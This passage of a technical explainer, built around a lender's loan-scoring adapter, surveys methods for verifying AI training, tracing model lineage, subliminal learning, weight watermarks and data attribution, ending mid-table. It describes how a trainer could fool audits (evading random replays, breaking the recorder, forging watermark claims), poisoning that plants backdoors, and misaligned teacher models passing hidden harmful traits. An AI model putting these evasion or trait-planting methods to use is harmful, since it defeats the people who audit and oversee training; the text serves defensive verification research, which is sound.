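The experiments did not include the ledger, and the protocol does not yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last to end at the model the trainer submits. The lender could therefore commit segments from an honest run on the 1,000 records, then submit an adapter trained on all 1,400. Comparing each segment's final hash with the next segment's starting hash, and the last hash with that of the submitted adapter, would prevent this.

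### Random variation between honest runs

Two honest runs of the same training procedure usually end with different weights, so a verifier who retrains the whole model can't check the trainer's work just by comparing the two models' weights. For example, a lender and an auditor who both train honestly on the same records would usually get different adapters. This might suggest that nobody can verify training, even in principle.

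Some of the variation comes from random choices by the training program, such as the starting weights and the order of the records. The lender can record these choices and the auditor can reuse them. The rest comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds back to 100 after adding each 0.4. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, divide long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. A tiny difference in one step alters the next gradient, and over thousands of steps the weights can move far apart.

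They have much less time to do so over a few dozen steps from the same starting weights. *SciCheck* therefore compares short segments and allows a tolerance, which the verifier sets at ten times the largest error it finds when repeating segments of its own run. This worked for two of the three model types without rejecting any honest runs. For the third, an image classifier, repeated segments varied so much that the tolerance reached 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the trainer never ran the segment. The verifier rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs of this type. It also accepted a forged run in which the trainer had computed 35 of the 50 steps in one of the chosen segments, because the resulting error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

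Other designs try to remove the variation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) saves the compiled program for a training step with all its inputs, so that the machine can run exactly the same step again. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) converts the weights to whole numbers on a fixed scale, so that the order of addition doesn't matter, and specifies how much approximation error is allowed elsewhere. Random variation makes it unreliable to compare two finished models, but training can still be verified. The trainer has to plan for this before the run starts, because an auditor can't recover the order of the batches or the intermediate weights from the adapter alone.

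### Statistical tests for training data

Searching the checkpoints for signs of the data takes less computation than repeating the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published a method for doing this in 2023. According to Liu and Sharma, the method works because a language model temporarily fits recent training examples too closely. If the lender claims that record 612 was in step 17, the checkpoint saved just after that step should predict the record's text unusually well, and the effect should fade in later checkpoints.

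Such a pattern is evidence that the lender used the record at about that time, but it is poor evidence that the lender used nothing else, because training on 400 extra records would leave much the same pattern for the 1,000 declared ones. When Liu and Sharma secretly added sequences to a training run, the 2023 method detected few of them.

*SciCheck* includes a different statistical test, which examines the gradients at each step. The test worked well against one crude kind of tampering, in which the attacker reversed the sign of at least 30 per cent of the gradient's entries. It could not detect a trainer who skipped part of the run and submitted lightly altered copies of statistics from the honest part. Each of the three detectors in the study ranked such a run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

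### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a computation without seeing its private inputs. The lender's software expresses each training step as equations that connect the old weights, the batch, the gradient and the new weights, then computes a short proof that all the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it is infeasible to produce a valid proof if any equation doesn't hold. An auditor could verify the loan adapter this way without seeing any borrower's details.

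Akgül and colleagues designed such a system for adapters. Before training, the lender publishes a hash of the starting model, the Merkle root of the dataset and a hash of a manifest that lists the training settings and the rules for choosing data. Each training step then gets a proof that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradient follows from the batch, and that the adapter changed as the manifest requires. The proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, which link it to the proofs for the neighbouring steps. Finally, the software combines the step proofs into one proof for the whole run.

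This is much stronger evidence than sampling that the lender used nothing else. If the lender trained on the 400 hidden records between two steps, the weights would change and the hashes would no longer link up. The system can also prove compliance with quotas. For example, it could show that at most 30 per cent of the records in each pass came from Ben, without revealing which records were in which batch.

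Proving each step on a GPU server took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, with texts of 2,048 tokens. Three passes over the loan records in batches of 64 take 48 steps, so proving them one after another would take about 13 minutes for the smaller adapter. A run of 10,000 steps would take nearly two days. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop verified it in under 0.2 seconds. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

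These figures make the method look practical for a small adapter, but they need independent confirmation. The timings are given with the size of the adapter and the length of the texts, but not the size of the base model. A larger base model should make each step slower to prove, because each text has to pass through the model's weights to produce a gradient, even though those weights stay fixed. Liu and Sharma consider most methods of this kind too slow for practical use, citing an earlier system, zkDL, with a reported time of just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

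### Secure hardware

The lender could also train the adapter inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor area in which Vana's validators examine files. The processor runs the training program and signs a statement containing the program's hash. If the program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the signed statement ties a particular dataset to a particular adapter. An auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a version whose code they have read.

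The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, but doesn't need to repeat any training. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such hardware can keep data confidential as well as protect the computation, while blockchains alone don't provide confidentiality. The lender could therefore use the loan records without showing them to the auditor.

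Akgül and colleagues tested a more limited arrangement. They put the software that chooses batches and enforces the settings inside the protected environment, but normally left the gradients and other intermediate results outside. This added 3 to 6 per cent to the training time. They argue that secure hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a trainer used or whether each update followed the rules, and they combine it with their zero-knowledge proofs. That limit is partly a result of their arrangement, because running all of the training inside the protected environment would give an auditor more evidence. The 3 to 6 per cent figure doesn't show how much time that would add.

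### Recording every step and replaying a few

*Training Witnesses* combines a training ledger with random replays, and most of the process runs on the trainer's own machine. At each step, a program running alongside the training software records hashes of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. It then computes a random number from the new record to decide whether to replay the step. In the main experiments, it replayed 1 per cent of steps. The program signs each entry with a single-use key, and an auditor later checks the signatures, the links between steps and the replay results.

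Hashing billions of weights in full after every step would take too long. Instead, the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller table that results. Changing only a few weights will almost certainly change the small table. An attacker could make balanced changes that leave it the same, but only by altering many weights at once, which a replay is more likely to detect.

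Liu and Sharma tested this by honestly training a model with 100 million weights, then trying to change its behaviour on chosen texts without altering the fingerprint. The fingerprint exposed every altered model they reported.

The ledger can also provide evidence that the lender did not use a particular record. For every batch, the program hashes each sequence of a set number of consecutive tokens. To check for record 612, an auditor hashes its text in the same way and searches the ledger. If the ledger accounts for every change to the weights, a failed search means that the text was not in the training run. Neither a contribution record nor the 2023 statistical method can provide this kind of evidence. The search finds only exact text, so a lender who reworded each record would leave no match. Full protection also requires the trainer to disclose its data and procedure. If the trainer releases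 only the weights, the method protects against undeclared data but can't confirm that the trainer left a particular record out of training.

The largest test ran on two GPUs and used a language model with 2.02 billion weights, about 4,000 times the size of *SciCheck*'s largest model. The system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. It almost always detected substituted data at the rates of tampering that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model.

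Those tests, however, spread the false data evenly over the run. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, a single false step has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, and the chance of detecting at least one reaches 95 per cent only at about 300 false steps. An attacker would therefore do better to pack the false data into as few steps as possible. Short runs also need a higher replay rate, because at 1 per cent the lender's 60-step run would have a 55 per cent chance of finishing without any replay. The lender could feasibly replay every step of a run that short.

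A more basic weakness is that the recording program runs on a computer the lender controls. The fast version of the system relies on the program's code being too scrambled to imitate, copy or change without leaving evidence, which Liu and Sharma state as an engineering assumption. A lender who broke the scrambling could skip the replay, sign false results and produce a ledger that passed every check. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that uses a cryptographic proof instead of the scrambled program, but the 1.19 figure is for the fast version.

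| Method | What the verifier does | Largest model tested | Cost | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ledger (Xu and colleagues) | Recomputes hashes | Simple classifier with 256 input features | Not measured for a language model | Write false entries from the start |
| Spot-checks (Nguyen and colleagues) | Trains a reference model and repeats random segments | About 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Tamper with a few segments, or submit a different model |
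| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | Checks one short proof | Base model's size not given with the timings | 17 to 31 seconds per step for the trainer | Mislabel the data before committing to it |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Checks a signed ledger | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19 per cent more training time | Break the recording program, or tamper with a few steps |

The lender's adapter is small enough that an auditor the lender trusts with its records could repeat the whole training run from the recorded starting weights and batch order. The more elaborate methods are useful when the run is too large to repeat or the data has to stay private.

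### Where the committed data came from

Even a perfect proof of training goes back only to the dataset the lender committed to, so any records Ben had copied from a fourth lender would still carry his name. Akgül and colleagues' system includes a source and a licence in the hash of each training example. It can prove that the trainer used only examples marked with a permitted licence, but not that they were marked correctly.

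A zkTLS proof of where the records came from would help, and Allen and colleagues note that a source's reputation is often a reasonable guide to the quality of its data. The original loan contracts or the borrowers could provide further evidence. A recorded origin is more credible when independent evidence like this agrees with it, and the training proof does not add to that credibility.

The proof also starts from the base model's existing weights, so it provides no evidence about the data the developer used to produce them.

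## Lineage through fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

The loan adapter's parents are the 1,000 loan records and the base model. The network has entries for the loan records. The lender can also record the exact version of the base model and a hash of its weights, but it usually can't find out everything the developer trained that model on.

Suppose each of the 1,000 loan records contains 500 tokens, for a total of 500,000. If the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, the loan records supplied roughly one token in every 30 million.

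### Tokens and influence

Records can influence a decision more than their share of the training tokens suggests. Ben's 300 records make up only about one token in 100 million, yet in the earlier example the risk estimate fell from 24 to 15 per cent when the lender left them out. The lender trains on the loan records last, goes over them several times and uses them to adjust the model for one task, while most of the 15 trillion tokens have little to do with whether a baker will repay a loan.

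An adapter's form also lets a small amount of data have a wide effect. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of base weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how thin the tables B and A are, and α scales the change. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many, but their product can change every entry in W.

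A small share of the training data can have a large effect on a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier poisoning experiments in which contaminating 0.01 per cent of a training set was enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger.

The token count is a better guide to how much the ledger leaves out. The base model learned to read a bank statement, do arithmetic and recognise an overdraft from data not recorded on the network. It may also have learned from web text to associate the baker's postcode with unpaid debts. If that association caused the refusal, searching the loan pool would not find its source.

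The lender's engineer can at least measure the adapter's combined effect by switching it off and running the baker's application again. If the base model alone estimates the baker's risk at 22 per cent, the lender would have refused the baker even without training on the loan records. This test works because the adapter is still a separate file, which is often no longer true once other developers build on the model.

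### Building models from models

| Operation | Parents a record can name | What it often loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training an adapter | Exact base model and specialised data | The base model's training data |
| Further fine-tuning | Previous model and new data | Earlier versions and their data |
| Merging weights | Every merged model and its proportion | Which parent supplied a behaviour |
| Distillation | Teacher, student's starting model and training text | The data that shaped the teacher |
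| Training on synthetic text | The text and the model that generated it | The generator's exact version, instructions and data |

Cesarano and Monperrus note that an adapter needs the exact version of the base model it was trained with, so the model's name alone isn't precise enough. They add that no dependency file states or enforces this requirement. Operators also often keep a model's name after quantising it, which means rounding its weights to make it cheaper to run. The rounding can change results near a decision boundary. An applicant whose risk estimate moved from 19.9 to 20.1 per cent would be refused under the lender's rule, even though the model's name in the record was the same.

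Further fine-tuning moves the original data another step away. Suppose a credit union permanently merges the lender's adapter into the base weights, then trains all the weights on 5,000 records of its own. It can name the lender's model and its own records as parents. Ana, Ben and Chen's records are now grandparents, and an auditor can trace them only if the lender published its own provenance record. The auditor can't switch off the merged adapter separately, and the later training may have strengthened or erased what the model learned from Ben. If the credit union then tunes the model on people's rankings of its answers, those rankings are another parent.

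Merging combines finished models, often by averaging their weights. If one weight is 0.30 in the loan model and 0.10 in a fraud-detection model, an equal merge gives 0.20. Weights of 0.25 and 0.15 would give the same result, so nobody can recover the parents from the merged model alone. The number of ancestors can also grow quickly. If every model merges two others, a model has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back. But a merge involves no training, so anyone with the parent models and the proportions can repeat the calculation. This makes a published merge easier to verify than a training run.

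In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher. A software company could ask the lender's model to assess 10,000 invented applications and train a smaller model on the answers. Even a complete ledger of the student's training data would contain none of the 1,000 loan records. An auditor who searched it for record 612 would find nothing, even though Ben's data helped shape the answers that the student copied.

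A dataset record captures even less of some kinds of distillation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a version in which the student writes the training text. The teacher gives a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. An archive of the text would contain only the prompts and the student's writing. It would omit the teacher's contribution, which is the probabilities, and the developer might never save those.

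Training on synthetic text creates the same kind of dependence, but the text can pass through several owners before anyone trains on it. Even if the first owner records which model generated the text, a later one may drop that record. The name of a commercial model may also refer to more than one version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent over three months. A dataset labelled "generated by GPT-4" could have come from either version.

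### Records in practice

Basic documentation is often missing long before a model has several generations of ancestors. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70 per cent of the time and wrong more than 50 per cent of the time. Licences should be relatively easy to record, since doing so requires no knowledge of how a model works.

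Model documentation has similar gaps. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had more than 1.7 million of them by mid-2025. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) report in *Blueprints of Trust* that over half of the site's repositories have incomplete documentation.

These gaps matter most when somebody finds a problem in a dataset and needs to identify the models it affects. Stable Diffusion and several other image generators were trained on LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained more than 1,000 items of child sexual abuse material, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. An engineer who found false defaults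 in Ben's records would face the same problem once other companies had fine-tuned, merged or distilled the lender's model.

### Subliminal learning

A complete list of a student model's training text may not show everything the student learned from its teacher model. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

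In the best-known experiment, the researchers made one copy of GPT-4.1 favour owls and asked it to generate lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the lists, then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, according to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE.

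The main control was a second student, trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. It chose the owl 12 per cent of the time. The comparison shows that training on just any list of numbers does not make GPT-4.1 prefer owls. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, a Turkish technology report, describes another control, in which the researchers showed a model the teacher's outputs without training it on them. The model did not pick up the trait.

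Harmful traits could also pass from teacher to student. EFE reports that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies, encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two models' identical starting weights. Giving the teacher a preference for owls changes many of its weights slightly, which also changes the numbers it tends to produce. Training the student to produce similar numbers tends to move its weights in a similar direction, so the student acquires the preference too. In a model with different starting weights, the changes that produce those numbers may be unrelated to owls.

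Later work suggests that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When they differed in starting weights and the order of training data, 19 per cent of students did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few gains were large, including one of 61 points.

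In an independent reproduction, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) also found that the effect is real but varies by trait and model. They trained student models on 10,000 filtered number lists for each trait. In the most striking case, a Qwen model gave Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. For some animals the preference moved in the opposite direction, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

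A more basic dispute is whether the effect depends on adapters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, one Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent before training.

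Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so it doesn't always require an adapter. But their models were far smaller than the Qwen model, which has about 7 billion weights, so Nief and colleagues' results are still good evidence that the effect is fragile in larger models. This is only limited reassurance in the loan case, because the lender is training an adapter and would probably use the same standing instructions each time it ran the agent.

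### Judging a record by reading it

Suppose Chen has only 50 real loan records and uses a language model to generate the other 150. The model has a hidden bias against small food businesses. Ana could read every generated record and find nothing wrong with the incomes, dates or repayments, and a pool's validation program could give the records a high score. If the lender's base model is the same one Chen used, the adapter might still acquire the bias.

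Nobody has shown this with loan records, and the traits in most of the experiments were simple preferences. But the experiments show that a record can look harmless and still carry a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number lists written by a teacher with a trait from lists written by a control. Its ROC-AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

The signal may be spread too thinly to find in a single record. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another open model. A slight excess of certain numbers across 10,000 lists can therefore reproduce part of the effect even when each list looks random.

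The effect of a record also depends on the model that learns from it. In the preliminary study *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used random numbers without a teacher model. They estimated which numbers would push a model away from a chosen animal, then left those numbers in the text but excluded them from the training error. This made the model more likely to name that animal as its favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between those trained by the same recipe with a different random start or data order.

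This treatment doesn't change the text, so a hash of the dataset would be the same with or without it. An auditor would need the training settings, including which tokens counted towards the error.

For model-generated data, knowing the generating model and its base is more useful than reading the records closely. Testing the generating model for bad tendencies helps, but it doesn't fully show how much of them the model will pass on. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of a preference from the end to the start of a teacher model's training documents, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias.

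### Signed claims and inventories

Cesarano and Monperrus propose that developers exchange lineage attestations, which are signed statements about what a model came from. The lender would sign a statement naming its base model and the root of the loan dataset, and the credit union would sign another naming the lender's model. Software could then follow the statements back to the loan records, or forward from a faulty record to every declared descendant.

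Existing formats for software attestations assume that each product has one parent and that anyone can repeat the step that made it. A merged or distilled model has several parents, and repeating its training may give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus also want the record to include decisions about which model to release. If the lender trained five adapters and chose the one that approved the fewest bad loans, that selection test helped determine the baker's outcome, even though it changed no weights.

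A signed claim can still be false, just like a signed contribution record. An attacker who controlled the lender's training computers could produce a poisoned adapter with a valid attestation. The kinds of training proof described earlier could support some claims, but each developer in the chain would have to supply a proof.

Developers also have reasons to disclose little. A data licence may forbid them to name the source, the training method may be a trade secret, and a list of sources could invite lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest attestations that reveal only a particular property. For example, a base-model developer might sign a claim that all its data had a permitted licence, without listing the datasets. That would help a lender worried about copyright, but it wouldn't help the baker find out which training data led the model to count a postcode against an applicant. Cesarano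 and Monperrus expect that regulation or contracts will have to make some disclosures compulsory.

An AI bill of materials is a simpler document that lists the datasets, models and software in a system. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose linking it to the model card, a short description of a model's purpose and limits. The credit union could use the list to find out which base model the lender used. Cesarano and Monperrus object that such documents describe individual items without connecting them across organisations, so someone still has to find and match the lists for each generation.

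Content credentials can record some of those connections. They are signed records from C2PA, a standards coalition best known for recording the origin of images and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use them for datasets and models, with parents listed as "ingredients", each with a location and a hash. The loan adapter's credential would list the base model and the loan dataset. A credential for the assessment of the baker could link to the adapter's credential and include the prompt.

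The guidance allows two ways to describe a model running with an adapter. The first treats the adapter as a fine-tuned model with the base as an ingredient. The second treats the base and the adapter as two models working together. This is clearer to readers who don't know how adapters work, but it lists the base twice. C2PA has not yet advised how to represent models that work together, so two developers could describe the same arrangement differently.

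A C2PA credential can include a base model's training data, but the developer has to supply it. C2PA also lets a developer state that others may not train on a model's outputs. An honest company can follow those terms, but another company could ignore them, distil the model and leave the teacher model out of its own credential.

### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark stored in the weights could provide evidence of a parent model even when a later developer leaves it out of the record. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a watermark for chains in which several developers fine-tune a model in turn. Each developer adds a short message using a private key and can later check for it without the original model or anyone else's key.

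The key selects a group of weights for each bit of the message and gives every weight a plus or minus sign. Suppose one group contains the weights 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, with the signs +, −, − and +. The signed sum is:

0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.2

A positive sum represents 1 and a negative sum represents 0. To store a 1 securely, the method raises the sum to at least 0.5. Here it moves each weight by 0.075 in the direction of its sign, giving 0.275, −0.175, 0.325 and 0.375. Later training can then change individual weights without altering the bit, as long as the sum stays positive. The method repeats each bit in many parts of the model and takes a weighted vote.

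Zhang and colleagues tested 32-bit watermark messages on three language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. They put each model through three rounds of full fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical data, adding a watermark before the first round and after every round. All four messages were fully readable at the end. In the medical test on the smallest model, average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell from 47.51 per cent in the original model to 47.30 per cent after the final round.

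The watermarks also survived moderate compression. When the researchers set 60 per cent of the weights to zero, the worst-affected message still had 84 per cent of its bits correct. Very aggressive fine-tuning reduced the figure to 78 per cent.

The method accepts a claim when at least 75 per cent of the bits match. In 200 trials with wrong keys, it accepted one. That is close to chance, since random guesses would match at least 24 of 32 bits about once in 286 attempts. Someone who kept trying new keys could therefore expect to find one that worked. They could also read out whatever bits a random key produced and claim those as their message. Developers could prevent both tricks by publishing a commitment to the key and message before releasing the model, which is a good use for a ledger.

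The watermark identifies people who had a chance to edit the weights. The lender could add one, but Ana, Ben and Chen could not because they only supplied data. Checking for a watermark also requires the model's weights, so the method doesn't work on a model offered only as an online service. The watermark doesn't show the order in which developers worked on the model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test merging or distillation. Averaging a marked model with an unmarked one would roughly halve the signal the mark added to each sum, so some bits might survive. A distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs and doesn't copy its weights, so the lender's watermark is unlikely to reach it, even if the student learned to refuse the same bakers.

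## Estimating which training data shaped an output

A complete lineage would list everything that went into the lender's adapter. Finding out which items led to the refusal requires working out what the adapter would have done without them.

The direct way to estimate how training data shaped an output is to retrain the model without that data, as the lender did to find the effect of Ben's records. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining when it removes one record at a time. Testing every record in the loan pool this way would take 1,000 extra training runs, or about a week on one GPU if each run took ten minutes.

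Measuring the influence of each training passage by retraining without it is infeasible for a base model. C4, the public web dataset used in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), has 365 million passages, so this would take 365 million training runs. Even a limited check of attribution scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar. Most methods therefore try to predict the result of retraining without doing it.

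### The influence function

The best-known prediction method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues derive it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) by asking what happens when one record gets slightly more weight in training.

Training looks for the weights θ* at which the average loss J is lowest, where the loss L(z, θ) is the model's error on a record z. At that lowest point the gradients of all the records cancel out. If record z gets a small extra weight ε, they no longer cancel, and the lowest point moves by some amount Δθ to a place where they do:

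∇J(θ* + Δθ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δθ) = 0

For a small move, the first term is roughly HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Dropping the terms that are too small to matter leaves:

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each of N records has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. An output f, such as the baker's risk estimate, then changes by:

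Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the training record gives the direction in which that record affects the weights. The inverse curvature matrix, H⁻¹, converts this direction into a change in the weights, which is large where the loss curves little and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of the output gives the effect of that change on the risk estimate. A record can have a large gradient but no influence on the baker's estimate if it changes only weights that don't affect that estimate.

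A model with a single weight shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the model learns the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its loss is half the squared difference between its weight and each number. Training gives a weight of 6. The gradient for the number 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, the curvature is 1, and the output is the weight itself, so its gradient is also 1. For removing 12, the influence function predicts a change of:

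(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so the true change is −2.

The prediction is too small because the formula treats the curvature as fixed. Each number contributes a quarter of the curvature, so removing 12 lowers it from 1 to 0.75. Dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct change, −2. The formula measures the effect of a tiny change in a record's weight and extends it in a straight line to complete removal.

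The error in predicting the effect of removing a single record shrinks as the dataset grows. If the model learned the mean of 1,000 numbers, the predicted change from removing one would be 99.9 per cent of the true change. The effect of removing a group is harder to predict. If Ben supplied 300 of the 1,000 numbers, adding up the predictions for each would give only 70 per cent of the true change, because removing all 300 takes away 30 per cent of the curvature.

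### Why deep networks make the error worse

The model of the mean has one best weight, and training finds it exactly. A neural network usually has many sets of weights with the same loss, so the loss is completely flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula has no clear meaning.

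The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and to add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the example of the mean, damping of 0.5 would shrink the predicted change from −1.5 to −1.

The repair also changes what the formula estimates. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the repaired version matches leave-one-out retraining poorly. It better approximates the effect of starting from the finished weights and adjusting the importance of one record, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights or outputs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this quantity remains meaningful even where it disagrees with retraining. For the lender, though, it describes small changes to the existing adapter, whereas training without Ben's records might have produced quite a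 different one.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* also examines systems whose outputs affect their later training data. If the lender retrains each year on the loans it granted, removing Ben's records this year would change who gets a loan, and therefore which records exist next year. An influence function for a fixed dataset doesn't account for this change in later data.

### Making the calculation affordable

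Even with the repair, the curvature matrix is far too large to invert. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, it has about 280 trillion entries.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which estimates each layer's curvature separately from two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the table above, each matrix has about 16.8 million entries. EK-FAC also adds a correction of the same size, so the total is three times as large as the table of weights. This calculation is needed only once per model. In their tests, EK-FAC was far faster than an older method that can need thousands of steps for every output, and about as accurate.

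Most of the remaining computation goes into the gradients of the training records. Computing one for every passage in a pretraining dataset costs about as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. They reduced this cost in two ways. One was to use a word search to choose 10,000 candidate passages. The other was to process dozens of outputs together, so that they could reuse each training gradient for all of them.

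TracIn, a 2020 method by Garima Pruthi and colleagues, avoids the curvature matrix by going back through the training run. At each saved checkpoint t, it compares the gradient of a training record z with the gradient of the case q that somebody wants to explain:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(q, θₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. Suppose the gradients at one checkpoint are (2, 1) for one of Ben's records and (3, −1) for the baker's application. Their dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 this adds 0.5 to the score. If the gradients at the next checkpoint are (1, 2) and (1, −1), their dot product is −1, and the same learning rate lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4. The positive total suggests that training on Ben's record made the refusal more likely.

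TracIn needs the checkpoints and a gradient for every record at each checkpoint. The lender would already have the checkpoints if it had saved them as evidence for a proof of training. TracIn doesn't calculate whether later training strengthened or erased a record's effect. Unrolling methods are more thorough because they follow the effect through every later step, but they require more computation.

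TRAK and TrackStar use random projection to save storage. An 8-billion-weight model has a gradient of about 8 billion numbers for each passage. Multiplying each gradient by a fixed random table produces a much shorter list and roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, kept 65,536 numbers per passage, which they computed once and could then compare with any new output. The index for C4 still took up 87 terabytes, but an index of the 1,000 loan records would need only about 260 megabytes.

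Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse matrix with sampling. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a version for large models. The program makes many slightly different versions of the trained weights and records the loss on a training record and the output in question for each version. If the output tends to rise when the loss on the record falls, the record gets a positive score. In the example of the mean, sampling weights around 6 with a variance of a quarter gives the same prediction as before, −1.5. Kreer and colleagues report that the method scales to models of about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens, and they list the choice of sampling settings as an open problem.

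In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model briefly towards the text it produced, and separately away from it, then measure which training records' losses change most. In the loan case, this would mean adjusting the adapter towards and away from the baker's assessment and finding the loan records whose losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods on models whose training data is known.

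### Sharing credit with Shapley values

All these methods ask what happens when one record changes and the others stay the same. That works badly when contributors' data overlaps, since removing either of two similar sets may change nothing. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, instead averages a contributor's effect over every possible combination of the others:

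φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out contributor i, including the empty group. Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the result of training on that group's data. For Ana, Ben and Chen, the lender needs the baker's estimated risk for all eight combinations of their data. The figures below are invented, but they match the earlier examples.

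| Records used for training | Estimated risk (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (base model only) | 22 |
| Ana | 20 |
| Ben | 28 |
| Chen | 17 |
| Ana and Ben | 26 |
| Ana and Chen | 15 |
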